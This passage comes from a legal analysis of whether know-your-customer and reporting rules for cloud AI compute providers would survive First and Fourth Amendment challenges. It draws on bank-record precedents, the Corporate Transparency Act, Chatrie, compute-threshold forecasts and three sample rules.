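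In *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision without deciding whether the fund's donors deserved protection. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members of Congress from answering in court for their legislative work, and the majority held that investigating the fund was part of that work. The Court still agreed in a footnote that the trial court had been right to hear the case initially. A group that receives a subpoena can refuse to obey and have a judge review it. If the subpoena goes to the group's bank instead and the bank complies, the group may have nothing left to contest.

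Because *Eastland* depends on Congress's immunity, the Commerce Department could not rely on it to defend its own regulations or subpoenas. A congressional committee that subpoenaed a cloud operator's customer files would be in a much stronger position.

### The tax protesters

After *Miller*, the government argued that a group had no more right than an individual depositor to object to a demand for bank records. Two federal appeals courts disagreed in cases about opponents of the income tax.

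Armin Moths was an officer of the United States Taxpayers Union, which campaigned to change the tax system. An IRS agent recognized his name in a newspaper article, checked his file and found that he had not submitted a complete tax return since 1968. The IRS then demanded five years of records for his accounts and the union's account at a bank in Lankin, North Dakota. The union offered testimony that the demand was hurting its organizing and fundraising, but the trial judge excluded it as irrelevant.

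The Eighth Circuit's *United States v. Citizens State Bank* (1980) held that the judge should have considered the union's evidence. If a group makes a plausible initial showing that disclosure would deter association, the government must show a compelling need for the records that identify members. The court suggested that the IRS start with statements and other "blind" records that would show the state of the account without naming contributors, and request more only if those records raised questions. The court sent the case back to the trial court and added that its decision would "only rarely" limit an IRS summons.

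*Grandbouche v. United States* (1983), a Tenth Circuit case also known as *In re First National Bank, Englewood*, arose from a grand jury subpoena for the bank records of two tax-protest groups. The trial court ruled that the groups had no standing because the records belonged to the bank. The bank gave the records to a prosecutor, who kept them under seal.

The Tenth Circuit reversed. It reasoned that *Miller* had rejected a challenge to a third-party subpoena because the depositor had no Fourth Amendment right in the records. But a group has a First Amendment right to associate privately, and disclosure deters its members equally whether officials get the names from the group or from its bank. The court ordered a hearing at which the government would have to show a compelling need if disclosure would probably deter association. It told the trial judge to consider whether the government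 could use the records with members' names removed.

The lack of a Fourth Amendment right therefore did not end the associational claim. The Tenth Circuit's reasoning would apply equally to a cloud operator's file, because a volunteer who fears exposure has little reason to care which company holds the login records. The court was less convincing when it cited *Eastland* as a case in which the Supreme Court had considered the merits of such a claim, since the justices had held that courts could not interfere with the Senate's subpoena.

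Example: Investigating a group's treasurer

A federal agency suspects that the treasurer of an immigrants' rights group has used the group's cloud account for a private business. It asks the operator for the entire file, including the login records of 40 volunteers. The group offers declarations from volunteers who would leave if the agency learned their names. A judge following the Eighth Circuit's approach might first allow the agency to see only the invoices and the number of chip-hours. If these showed heavy use that the group could not explain, the agency would have a better case for learning who had logged in.

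Both appeals courts were reviewing demands for particular groups' records, and neither held that the groups would ultimately win. The groups also had unusually convincing grounds for fear, because they criticized the tax system and the government wanted their supporters' names for tax-related investigations. Most cloud customers have no such conflict with the Commerce Department.

A group that objects to disclosure must offer specific evidence, as a later case shows. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit refused to block a congressional committee's subpoena for the telephone records of Kelli Ward, who chaired the Arizona Republican Party. Ward and her husband had said they used their phones for medical practice, family and political calls. The judges found these statements too vague to show that the numbers would reveal anyone's private membership, according to the ruling as quoted in *CA9*, a blog post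 on the case. Otherwise, the court reasoned, anyone who had discussed politics by telephone could object to a subpoena. By the same standard, a group that uses cloud services would need to explain whom its login records identified and why disclosure would make those people leave.

### Congress's reply to Miller

Congress restored some of depositors' privacy in the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978. A federal agency that wants a customer's bank records must generally get the customer's consent or use a subpoena, warrant or other prescribed procedure. Many of these procedures require the agency to notify the customer first and allow time to object in court. This partly addresses the ACLU's concern about notice in *Shultz*.

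However, the Act protects only individuals and partnerships of up to five people, so it would not have entitled the ACLU or the Arkansas Republicans to notice. It also binds only the federal government and does not restrict reports that other federal laws require, such as those on large cash transactions.

The Right to Financial Privacy Act exempts grand jury subpoenas from most of its requirements. A bank may usually tell the customer about a subpoena, but the Justice Department's *Prohibiting Banks from Notifying Customers of Grand Jury Subpoenas* describes two exceptions. A court can order the bank to delay telling the customer, and telling the customer is a crime if the investigation concerns offenses against a financial institution or its regulator.

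The Right to Financial Privacy Act covers financial institutions, so it does not protect cloud customers. It shows that Congress can require notice to customers even where the Constitution may not require it. A compute statute could include a similar procedure, which would be more useful to advocacy groups if it covered organizations as well as individuals.

### The Corporate Transparency Act

The most recent large financial register recorded companies' owners instead of their transactions. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021, over President Trump's veto, to stop criminals from hiding behind anonymous shell companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026), the reporting duty began in January 2024 and applied to tens of millions of American and foreign entities. They had to identify the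 people who owned or controlled them to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that enforces the Bank Secrecy Act.

The Act defined a beneficial owner much as the Commerce proposal did. The register therefore tested whether the government can require organizations to identify the people in charge of them. It was a weaker test of whether the government can demand the names of members and donors, because the Act did not require those names and exempted charities and most other tax-exempt nonprofits.

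Some challengers did raise First Amendment claims, including the plaintiffs in *Firestone v. Yellen*, in Oregon, and the Community Associations Institute, which represents condominium and homeowners' associations and sued in Virginia. Volunteers often run these associations, and many did not qualify for the nonprofit exemption. Federal district courts refused to block the Act in both cases, in September and October 2024. These preliminary rulings are limited authority, but they suggest that judges will not readily treat a list of owners and directors as a membership list.

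In the case that went furthest, which raised different issues, a federal district court in Alabama ruled for the National Small Business Association in 2024, holding that Congress had no power to pass the Corporate Transparency Act. When the government appealed, Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), one of the two charities that won *Bonta*, filed a brief supporting the association.

The Eleventh Circuit reversed on December 16, 2025. It held that the Corporate Transparency Act was a proper use of Congress's power over interstate commerce and did not violate the Fourth Amendment, according to Holland & Knight (2025). The court wrote that the Act "facially regulates economic activity", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Corporate Transparency Act Block Lifted After Trump Rule Shakeup* (2025). Cranfill Sumner's *The Eleventh Circuit Upholds the CTA, But the Compliance Picture Remains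 Unsettled* explains that the court saw the Act as a limit on anonymous activity by companies.

The ruling would help a government defend its power to identify the owners of cloud customers. But the court was answering arguments about congressional power and searches, so the ruling is not a precedent against an associational claim.

By then the register no longer covered most of the companies it had been designed for. FinCEN exempted American companies through an interim rule in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent in August 2026. It also announced that it would delete the information U.S. persons had already reported. Only certain foreign companies registered to do business in the United States still have to report, and only about their foreign owners.

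The government told the Supreme Court that the new rule might leave the small-business group with nothing to litigate (MLex, *New rule may render Corporate Transparency Act case moot*). The group replied that a future administration could restore the duty for American companies (Law360, *Corp. Transparency Law Unconstitutional, Justices Told*). On October 5, 2026, the Court declined to hear this case and another brought by the National Federation of Independent Business (MLex, *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court*, 2026). The denial leaves the Eleventh Circuit's decision in place but does not mean the justices agree with it.

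Most people in the surviving register have a weak First Amendment claim or none, because under *AOSI* foreigners abroad have no constitutional rights. The Commerce proposal would require cloud operators to screen Americans in order to find foreign customers, but the register requires no such screening because foreign companies report their own owners.

### Cash reports at $200

The Treasury tested Powell's limit in March 2025, when FinCEN ordered check cashers, money transmitters and similar businesses in 30 California and Texas ZIP codes near the Mexican border to report cash transactions of more than $200. The usual threshold was still $10,000. Federal judges in both states temporarily blocked the order for some of the businesses that sued.

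This change probably counts as a "significant extension" of reporting, if any does. Adjusted for inflation, $200 in 2025 equals about $30 in 1974, less than 1/300 of the threshold that the Court upheld in *Shultz*. A worker who cashed a paycheck or sent money to a parent could end up in a government report. But the order covered only cash transactions in a small area, and cash reveals less about a person's political ties than checks made out to a party or a church. The order is therefore a better test of Powell's general concern about privacy than of the ACLU's claim.

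The order also shows that the size of a threshold can matter more than the type of report. Inflation had already made the $10,000 limit much stricter, since a limit that kept pace with prices would have been about $65,000 in 2025. A fixed compute threshold would tighten in much the same way.

### Bank and compute reporting compared

The comparison below is between the bank rules as they stood in *Shultz* and the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal. The main difference for associational privacy is that a group's bank records can identify its donors through the checks it deposits, while a cloud provider's file on the group usually identifies only the people who run the group or who pay for or use its account.

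| Feature | Bank rules in 1974 | Compute proposal of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the records | Banks | Companies that rent out basic computing resources |
| Whom they identify | New account holders, American or foreign | Foreign customers and owners, after screening everyone |
| Main records | Identity, statements and larger checks | Identity, payment details, IP addresses and access times |
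| How long they keep them | Usually five years | At least two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it |
| Supporters the records may reveal | Donors whose checks the group deposits | People who log in, and occasionally a donor who pays the bill |
| What triggers a report by the company | A cash transaction of more than $10,000 | A foreign customer's training run that could produce a model of concern |
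| Who receives the report | IRS | Department of Commerce |
| What the report contains | Identity, and the amount and type of transaction | Identity, and the size, dates, methods and security of the training run |
| What the company already knows | Most of it | Billing and usage, but often not methods or past security incidents |
| Further demands | The Treasury had given up its power to order extra reports | The department can ask more questions, with no outer limit on the subject |

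## How the claims change with the depth of reporting

Under the cash-reporting rules, banks mostly gave the government information they already had. A compute rule could demand much more, from a customer's name up to the contents of its model. As the demands go deeper, the constitutional claims that the government is conducting an unreasonable search and forcing the operator to speak generally grow stronger. The association claim doesn't necessarily grow stronger, because a list of names can reveal more about a group than a technical report on its model.

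Lu offers the most useful way to sort these demands. In Lu's view, the government may generally require operators to report objective facts they already hold, such as who rented the chips and for how long, but it raises constitutional problems when it makes them judge what a model could do or open data that a customer has encrypted.

| Information | What the operator can see | What it could reveal about an advocacy group |
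|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment | All of it | Who runs the group, pays the bill and logs in |
| Chips and hours | All of it, even if the customer encrypts everything | The size and timing of a project |
| Purpose or capability | What the customer says, and hints from usage | The cause it is working on, or the operator's guess |
| Data, code and model | Potentially everything, or almost nothing under confidential computing | Drafts, messages, and the names of members or people it helps |

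### Identity and payment details

Encryption does not hide a customer's name from the operator, which needs it for billing. The customer's Fourth Amendment claim is weak here because of *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). In that case, police had a telephone company record the numbers dialed from a robbery suspect's home. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search, because callers know they are giving the numbers to the company, and a number doesn't disclose what anyone said. Lu applies the same reasoning to the transaction records of a cloud account.

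In a more recent case, the IRS demanded in 2016 that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, hand over records on all its American customers who had made transactions from 2013 to 2015. The IRS later limited the demand to people with at least $20,000 of one type of transaction in a year, which still covered 14,355 accounts. A federal court in California ordered Coinbase to provide names, birth dates, addresses, taxpayer numbers, transaction logs and statements, but excluded its know-your-customer files and its correspondence with customers.

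James Harper, a Coinbase customer, sued after the IRS wrote to him about his account. In *Harper v. Werfel*, Judge Lipez (2024) wrote for the First Circuit that Harper had no reasonable expectation of privacy in these records. He had given the information to Coinbase voluntarily, and the exchange used it in its ordinary business, much as the bank did in *United States v. Miller*. Lipez accepted that linking a name to a Bitcoin address can expose a long history of transactions on a public ledger, but he did not think that this, or the IRS's demand for thousands of people's records at once, changed the answer. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, by then called *Harper v. O'Donnell*, in June 2025.

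The Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) weakened one argument behind that ruling. Police investigating a robbery at a Virginia credit union had used a warrant to get Google's location records for phones within 150 meters, which led them to Okello Chatrie. The Court had already held in *Carpenter* that obtaining a week of phone location records is a search, and it now held, 6–3, that obtaining two hours of records was too. Five justices relied on Chatrie's reasonable expectation of privacy, while Justice Gorsuch treated the records as Chatrie's property. The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

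The ruling applies even though a technology company held the records, as WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) explains. The government had argued that Chatrie chose to turn on Google's location feature, but the Court answered that nearly everything people do on a smartphone requires a similar choice. That answer makes it harder to rely, as Lipez partly did, on the fact that Coinbase's customers choose to make each transaction. But the comparison with bank records still holds, because the Court again distinguished location data from "telephone numbers and bank records". A cloud customer's name and card number are much more like bank records than like location data.

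Access logs are harder to classify. Lu notes that several appeals courts have found no reasonable expectation of privacy in an IP address. But over several years, the dated logs in the Commerce proposal could show roughly where a volunteer was whenever they worked. Google's records were far more precise, locating a phone to within about 20 meters every two minutes. A customer could now argue that a long access log deserves similar protection, but most courts would probably disagree.

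Another objection is that customers don't volunteer information the law makes them provide. The Volokh Conspiracy's *DeFi Gives Financial Privacy*, an article commissioned by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, makes this argument about rules that would force cryptocurrency users to deal through intermediaries. The argument applies better to the home addresses of beneficial owners, which an operator might never ask for otherwise, than to payment details. But the Supreme Court held in *Miller* that a bank's legal duty to keep records made no difference, so lower courts could hardly accept the argument for a cloud account.

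### Hotel registers and the operator's own rights

An operator has Fourth Amendment rights in its own business records, even where its customers have none. Los Angeles required hotels to record details such as guests' names, addresses and payment methods, and to show the register to any police officer on demand. Hotel owners challenged the inspections but not the duty to keep a register.

In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the hotel owners. Police had been able to arrest an owner for refusing to show the register, even if no neutral official had considered whether the demand was proper. The Court required an opportunity for such a review. This protection is modest, because an officer could still issue an administrative subpoena without probable cause, and the hotel would have to decide whether to contest it.

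A hotel guest who wanted privacy therefore depended on the hotel to object, and cloud customers would likewise depend on their operator. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have required operators to give customer records to the attorney general on request. The Commerce proposal would give operators 15 days to answer follow-up questions. Either rule would be vulnerable under *Patel* if operators could not contest a demand before facing a penalty.

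In *Airbnb v. City of New York* (2019), a federal district court considered automatic reports, which were not at issue in *Patel*. A city ordinance required home-rental platforms to send monthly reports on their hosts, including names, addresses and earnings. The court blocked the ordinance because the platforms were likely to win their Fourth Amendment claim. This was a preliminary ruling by a trial court, and an operator relying on it would have to reconcile it with *Shultz*, in which the Supreme Court upheld automatic reports of large cash transactions. The *Airbnb* ruling would be more useful against monthly reports on every customer than against reports on a few very large training runs.

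### Names as compelled speech

The operator could also object that a reporting duty forces it to speak. The lenient test for laws that make businesses disclose plain commercial facts comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to mention those costs, reasoning that an advertiser has little constitutional interest in withholding accurate facts about the service.

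Under the current test, as Lu summarizes it, the information must be purely factual and uncontroversial, and the requirement must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome. Routine account details should pass because operators already collect them.

*Zauderer* is an imperfect precedent for reports to the government because it concerned a lawyer's advertising to clients. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit declined to apply it to reports that California required from social media companies about how they handled hate speech and similar content, because the court did not consider the reports commercial speech. For simple identity reports, it probably matters little that the recipient is the government. In *United States v. Sindel* (1995), the Eighth Circuit rejected a lawyer's compelled-speech objection to naming clients who had paid in cash, because he only had to give the government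 information, not spread a message.

Lu's First Amendment analysis concerns only the operator's speech, so it leaves open the customers' claim to private association. A membership list, such as the one Alabama demanded from the NAACP, is purely factual, and it is also uncontroversial if that only means nobody disputes the names on it. Names are therefore among the easiest things to make an operator report under *Zauderer*, but they can be among the hardest to justify demanding under *NAACP v. Alabama* if they identify a group's supporters.

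### Chips and hours

An operator can count the chips and hours a customer uses, no matter how thoroughly the customer encrypts its work. Under *Smith*, the Fourth Amendment probably does not protect these figures either.

*Chatrie* probably doesn't change that. The Supreme Court thought Google's location records were more the user's own than a telephone company's records are, partly because users consult and edit their location history like a journal. Cloud customers also consult their usage figures, but they can't edit their bills.

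Chip-hours are also plainly factual, so the operator has little basis for a compelled-speech claim. The total number of operations is only an estimate. If a rule required only the chip-hours and let officials calculate the total, the operator would not have to vouch for the estimate.

Usage figures reveal little about a group's membership. They could show that a campaign organization tripled its computing in the month before an election, which might interest its opponents, but they would not identify anyone. The organization would find it hard to argue that supporters would leave because the government knew how many chips the organization rented.

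The government can learn little about danger from the same figures. Some dangerous models fall below the threshold, and Lu points out that a customer can split a large project into pieces that also fall below it. One training run may produce a translation tool, while another of equal size produces a program that finds software vulnerabilities. Officials therefore have a reason to ask operators what a model can do.

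### The operator's judgment of a model

Lu objects that the Commerce proposal did not explain who would determine whether a model could help with malicious cyber activity, or how. An operator might know what a customer had told its sales staff and how many chips the customer was using, but it could not examine the model if the customer used confidential computing. Even developers often learn what their models can do only by testing them after training.

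Courts treat some conclusions as fact rather than opinion. In *R J Reynolds Tobacco v. FDA* (2024), the Fifth Circuit accepted federal warnings about the effects of smoking as factual because they rested on established facts. In 2023, the Ninth Circuit rejected a California cancer warning about the weedkiller glyphosate because there was no strong scientific consensus that it causes cancer. A prediction that a partly trained model will help hackers is closer to the glyphosate warning.

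The Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) also supports Lu's distinction between facts and judgments. A California law required online businesses to write reports on how their services might harm children. The court held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment because businesses would have to give their opinions about potential harm.

The government could answer that banks have long had to report transactions they suspect are criminal, which also takes judgment. But a bank can see the payments it judges, whereas an operator may have no access to the model. A rule requiring operators to report specific things they know, such as a customer's statement that it is building malware, would be easier to defend than one requiring them to rate models for danger.

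A description of a model's purpose could also reveal a group's cause. For example, an operator might report that a migrants' aid group was training a model to help people avoid border surveillance. The group might never see the report or have a chance to correct it. If the report also named volunteers who had logged in, it would link them to a description of the group's aims that the group might dispute. This could do more damage than a list of names alone.

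### When an operator searches for the government

An operator might have to inspect a customer's files to judge a model. The Fourth Amendment would apply if the operator did so as the government's agent. Most of the relevant cases concern child sexual abuse material, which online services must report if they find it but don't have to look for. Many services search for it anyway by hash matching, in which software computes a short digital fingerprint of each file and compares it with those of known images.

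Appeals courts use different tests to decide whether the company is a government agent. According to Lu, the Fifth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits consider whether the government knew of the search and went along with it, and whether the company meant to help the government. The Sixth and Eighth Circuits ask whether the company performed a public function, acted under compulsion or cooperated with the government.

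In *United States v. Miller* (2020, unrelated to the bank case of the same name), the Sixth Circuit held that Google was not a government agent, because no law required it to match hashes. In *United States v. Bebris* (2021), the Seventh Circuit accepted Facebook's brief statement that it had an independent business purpose for scanning.

If the government ordered an operator to monitor training, the operator would find it harder to show such a purpose. Lu found no public indication that the leading operators examine the details of customers' models. Operators could point to their acceptable use policies, which prohibit some malicious uses, but they have apparently enforced these policies without inspecting training runs.

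Government encouragement may be enough to bring a private search under the Fourth Amendment. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules allowed but did not require railroads to conduct certain drug and alcohol tests. The Supreme Court still applied the Fourth Amendment, because the government had removed legal obstacles to the tests and made clear that it wanted them and their results. A similar argument could be made about the Commerce proposal, which offers to exempt operators from identification duties if they monitor accounts for abuse.

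Even after a private search, officials generally need a warrant to go further than the company did. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit ruled against the government because an agent had opened files that Google's software had flagged but no Google employee had viewed. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits have allowed officials to open files in similar circumstances. An operator could prevent this dispute by having employees review each flagged training run, but the more they did to help investigators, the more the operator would look like a government agent.

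### Data, code and the model itself

A group's files can reveal much more than its account details. For example, an immigrants' rights group might train a model on interviews with named asylum seekers, and its code might record which volunteer wrote each part.

How much of this an operator can read depends on the customer's security. Ordinary encryption protects files in storage and in transit over a network, but the machine must normally decrypt the data to work on it. Confidential computing protects data during processing too. Lu reports that Amazon's and Microsoft's customers can also keep their own encryption keys. Customers who don't use these protections rely more on the operator's promise not to look.

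The customer's Fourth Amendment claim is strongest here. Lu compares encrypted data to the contents of a locked container, which the police usually need a warrant to open. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption is closer to writing in code or a foreign language, neither of which historically created a right to privacy. Lu cites the reply that encryption excludes people as a lock does, because an outsider can learn a language but cannot readily guess a key.

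This debate matters less after *Chatrie*. The Supreme Court listed emails, documents and photographs as examples of what a user "reasonably views as his own" even on Google's servers, and it did not require encryption. The Court did not need that remark to decide the case and was discussing individuals' phones. Still, five justices joined the opinion, and a lower court could reasonably apply its reasoning to an advocacy group's working files.

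The government probably could not avoid the problem by asking the operator to read the files and report only its conclusions. The majority in *Chatrie* found a search even though, as Justice Alito pointed out in his dissent, police had received a spreadsheet of facts drawn from Google's files rather than the files themselves.

The government's best reply may be that customers agreed to inspection in the terms of service. In *United States v. Bohannon* (2020), a federal court in California held that a man had consented to Microsoft's scanning of his stored files by accepting its terms. But in *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit held that customers kept their expectation of privacy in emails even though the provider had reserved a right of access. Lu finds that the large operators do not expressly announce monitoring for law enforcement in their terms. The operators could add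 such a clause, and customers who need thousands of chips would have few other providers to choose from.

### Whether a backdoor is speech

If the operator cannot read a customer's data, the government might order it to build a way in (a backdoor). Lu argues that this would be compelled speech. Courts have recognized that code can express ideas, and the operators' security software reflects their public commitment to privacy. On this view, an operator forced to write code that defeats its own encryption would convey a message it rejects. Lu would apply strict scrutiny and expects an order for a general backdoor to fail, because it would expose a great many customers while the dangerous ones could encrypt their data themselves.

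The main objection is that a backdoor is purely functional. One of Lu's main authorities is *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which a law professor wanted to publish encryption code online. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment covered the code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. An operator's backdoor would serve only to open customers' files, so nobody would read it to learn about programming.

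Lu replies that encryption software can be both functional and expressive, especially when a company has built its public image on privacy. That seems too broad, because an emissions limit does not force a carmaker to speak, even if the carmaker advertises powerful engines. Since 1994, Congress has also required telephone companies to design their networks so that police can carry out lawful wiretaps, which involves writing software. The same statute generally does not require a company to decrypt messages when it lacks the key, but that limit was Congress's choice and not a court's ruling on free-speech grounds.

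In 2016, a dispute between Apple and the FBI could have tested the argument. A federal judge ordered Apple to help the FBI bypass the security of an attacker's iPhone, and Apple would have had to write new software to comply. Apple challenged the order, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts resolved the question.

Lu's argument would be stronger if the government made an operator deceive its customers. In confidential computing, the hardware can sign a statement of what software is running, and customers check it before they upload anything. An operator that had to vouch for a machine it knew to be insecure would be making a false statement. The government could avoid this objection by letting the operator tell customers about the backdoor. The customer's Fourth Amendment claim therefore seems to protect encrypted files more reliably than the operator's speech claim.

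The government could also forbid operators to offer confidential computing at all. An article in The Volokh Conspiracy compares bans on privacy tools to a law against cars with separate trunks, passed so that the police could search more of each car without probable cause. It argues that such a law would probably be unconstitutional but concedes that no precedent directly addresses the question.

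### Checks built into the chips

Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, discuss a technical alternative, software built into AI chips that could help verify what a developer is doing without exposing all its data. They treat privacy mainly as a problem of design and trust, and ask who would do the checking and how the checkers would secure the data they collected. They expect companies to resist even limited checks, although leading AI developers had already promised the government some cooperation on safety. Lu also favors tools that would confirm compliance and reveal little else.

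Bernabei and colleagues would let the chips record whether a training run had passed a compute threshold, or take snapshots of the model's weights, but would not let them collect the training data. The two kinds of record are very different constitutionally. The threshold record discloses one objective fact about usage. A snapshot copies part or all of the model, and researchers have recovered passages of training text from finished models. If a group had trained its model on members' messages, the government could recover some of those messages, and the names in them, from the snapshot.

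## Whether the rules would survive exacting scrutiny

No court has applied exacting scrutiny to a know-your-customer rule for cloud compute, so any claim about whether one would survive is a prediction. Much of the answer depends on the rule's scope. The three sample rules below run from narrow to broad.

| Sample rule | Whom operators must identify | What they report to the Commerce Department |
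|---|---|---|
| A. Foreign-customer rule | Customers that rent enough compute to train a large model | Foreign customers training large models that could help with cyberattacks, with their names, owners, payment details and access logs |
| B. Large-run rule | Customers, American or foreign, whose training runs exceed 10^26 operations | Names, owners, payment details, and the size and dates of the run |
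| C. All-accounts rule | Everyone who opens an account | Verified identity and the purpose of the customer's work |

The foreign-customer rule uses the trigger from the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal but requires checks only on large renters. The proposal would require checks on everyone who opens an account, which is closer to the all-accounts rule. Under all three sample rules, the department would keep the reports confidential.

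Each rule would also need a basis in statute. Mark and Scher expect agencies to need new legislation before they could require government approval of AI models. Agencies would probably also need legislation to require routine reports on American customers, because the emergency powers behind the 2024 proposal concern foreign threats. Even if Congress passed such a statute, the First Amendment questions would remain.

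### How many customers a threshold would catch

Very few developers have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI lists 33 public models, released or announced by mid-2025, that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train. They came from 12 developers, all companies. Only two of the models have an estimate above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Several others have no numerical estimate. xAI and Anthropic are both American, so the foreign-customer rule would not have covered them, and xAI trained Grok-3 on its own machines.

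The number of AI models that exceed compute thresholds is rising quickly. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, assume that the world's AI computing grows about fourfold a year. They allocate 30% to 40% of it to training models for release, and divide that share among large and small models according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from expected spending on the largest training run.

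| Forecast | Threshold | Models above it |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, start of 2027 | 10^26 | About 30 (10 to 80) |
| Kumar and Manning, end of 2028 | 10^26 | 81 (45 to 148) |
| Kumar and Manning, end of 2028 | 10^25 | 165 (103 to 306) |
| Epoch AI, 2030 | 10^26 | 235 (61 to 528) |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% confidence intervals, while Epoch AI's come from a cautious and an aggressive scenario. Both forecasts count models rather than cloud customers. One company may train several models, and some of the largest developers use their own chips. Neither forecast covers models that developers keep secret. Even so, the large-run rule would probably now reach dozens of customers, not thousands.

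The government loses this argument at lower thresholds. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably been trained with more than 10^23 operations by May 2025. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international AI agreements, one of which would start monitoring at 10^22 operations. A training run of that size costs about $14,000 at $2 a chip-hour. EleutherAI's volunteers used nearly six times as much compute to train GPT-NeoX-20B.

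### Who could sue

An organization can challenge a rule that would expose its members, but it must show that the rule is likely to apply to it. Almost no advocacy group could show this for the foreign-customer and large-run rules, because few will ever train a model large enough to trigger them. Under the all-accounts rule, any group with a cloud account could sue.

The group would probably not have to prove that an official had read its report. In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), a challenge to the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records, the Second Circuit held that the ACLU could bring a freedom-of-association claim because the agency had collected its records, whether or not an analyst had looked at them. The court then found the program unlawful because Congress had not authorized it, so it did not decide the associational claim.

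An operator might also sue on its customers' behalf. It has its own injury because it must pay to comply and faces penalties if it refuses. The Supreme Court has often let sellers in that position rely on their customers' rights. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), a beer seller challenged an Oklahoma law that set a higher drinking age for men than for women. In *Virginia v. American Booksellers Association* (1988), booksellers raised the First Amendment rights of book buyers.

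The government would answer by citing *California Bankers Association v. Shultz*, in which the Court doubted that a bankers' association could assert depositors' rights. It could add *Kowalski v. Tesmer* (2004), in which the Court held that two lawyers could not assert the rights of clients they did not yet have. But the Court also said in *Kowalski* that it is more lenient about such suits when enforcing a law against the plaintiff would violate other people's rights. A reporting rule fits that description, because it exposes customers only when the operator obeys it.

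The case with the most similar facts is *Amazon.com v. Lay* (2010), which involved Amazon's retail business. North Carolina's tax department already had detailed lists of what customers in the state had bought, and it wanted information that would identify them. A federal district court in Washington State held that the First Amendment protected customers from having the department link their names to the books, music and films they had bought. Several customers had joined the lawsuit, so the ruling doesn't show that Amazon could have won alone.

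Courts would therefore probably let an operator raise its customers' claims. The operator would still need evidence from those customers, because it doesn't know which volunteers or donors would leave. It might also prefer not to sue. Microsoft, for example, has asked for mandatory screening.

### The foreign-customer rule

Most customers reported under this rule would have no First Amendment claim, since the Supreme Court held in *AOSI* that foreign organizations abroad have no constitutional rights. A challenge would have to come from foreigners living in the United States or from Americans who appear in a foreign customer's file, such as a donor who paid the bill or a programmer who logged in from home.

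The government would say that these people took part in a large commercial purchase and that the file doesn't show what they believe. That is true of an engineer at a foreign company, but it is less convincing for an American who gives time or money to a foreign human rights group, because the report would reveal support for a cause.

The parties would also disagree about which level of scrutiny applies. The government would ask for rational-basis review and cite *Shultz*, in which the Court upheld reporting requirements for foreign financial transactions. But that was a Fourth Amendment ruling, and the Court left the ACLU's associational claim for later. The challengers would reply that under *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*, a possible deterrent effect on association is enough to trigger exacting scrutiny. A judge who thought the rule valid might avoid the dispute by assuming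 that exacting scrutiny applied and upholding the rule anyway. The Supreme Court did something similar in *TikTok v. Garland*, where it assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied.

The government's interest is very strong. In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), which concerned a former intelligence officer's passport, the Court wrote that no governmental interest is more compelling than national security. Courts do ask for some connection between that interest and the activity at issue, so challengers could argue that invoking national security is not enough to justify rules covering a particular training run. But in *TikTok* and *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, the justices gave considerable weight to the government's own assessment of a foreign danger.

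The government can defend the fit of these rules with an argument that California lacked in *Bonta*. California could wait for a complaint about a charity and then send a subpoena, because people who lose money to a fraud often notice. But when a foreign intelligence service trains a model to find software vulnerabilities, nobody outside the data center may know, and by the time anyone complains, the model is in use. That is a good reason to collect some information before there is a suspect, although no court has yet accepted this argument for compute rules.

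The rule's wording is harder to defend. An operator cannot easily tell whether an unfinished model "could help with cyberattacks", so it would probably report any large foreign customer to be safe. Similarly unclear wording counted against California in *Doe v. Harris*. Requiring access logs in the initial report is another weakness, since officials could request them later if a report raised concerns. An agency could fix both problems by publishing a threshold for the number of computing operations and removing the logs from the initial report.

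The foreign-customer rule would therefore probably survive a facial challenge, at least if it had a clear threshold. An American with evidence of likely reprisals might still win an order keeping their name out of a report.

### The large-run rule

American customers have full First Amendment rights, so the large-run rule is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than the foreign-customer rule. But almost all the customers who can pay for a run of 10^26 operations are companies. A commercial laboratory has a weak associational claim, because the report would identify its executives and investors. The government would therefore ask for rational-basis review, and would probably get it for most reported customers.

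A few customers could have a better argument for exacting scrutiny.

Example: An anonymous foundation

Twelve universities and two foundations set up a nonprofit to train an open medical model, using 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The operator's report lists the nonprofit, its directors and whoever paid. The universities have announced their part, so the report reveals nothing new about them. But one foundation has given anonymously and paid the operator directly, so its name is in the payment record. It could ask a court to keep its name out of the report while the operator discloses everything else.

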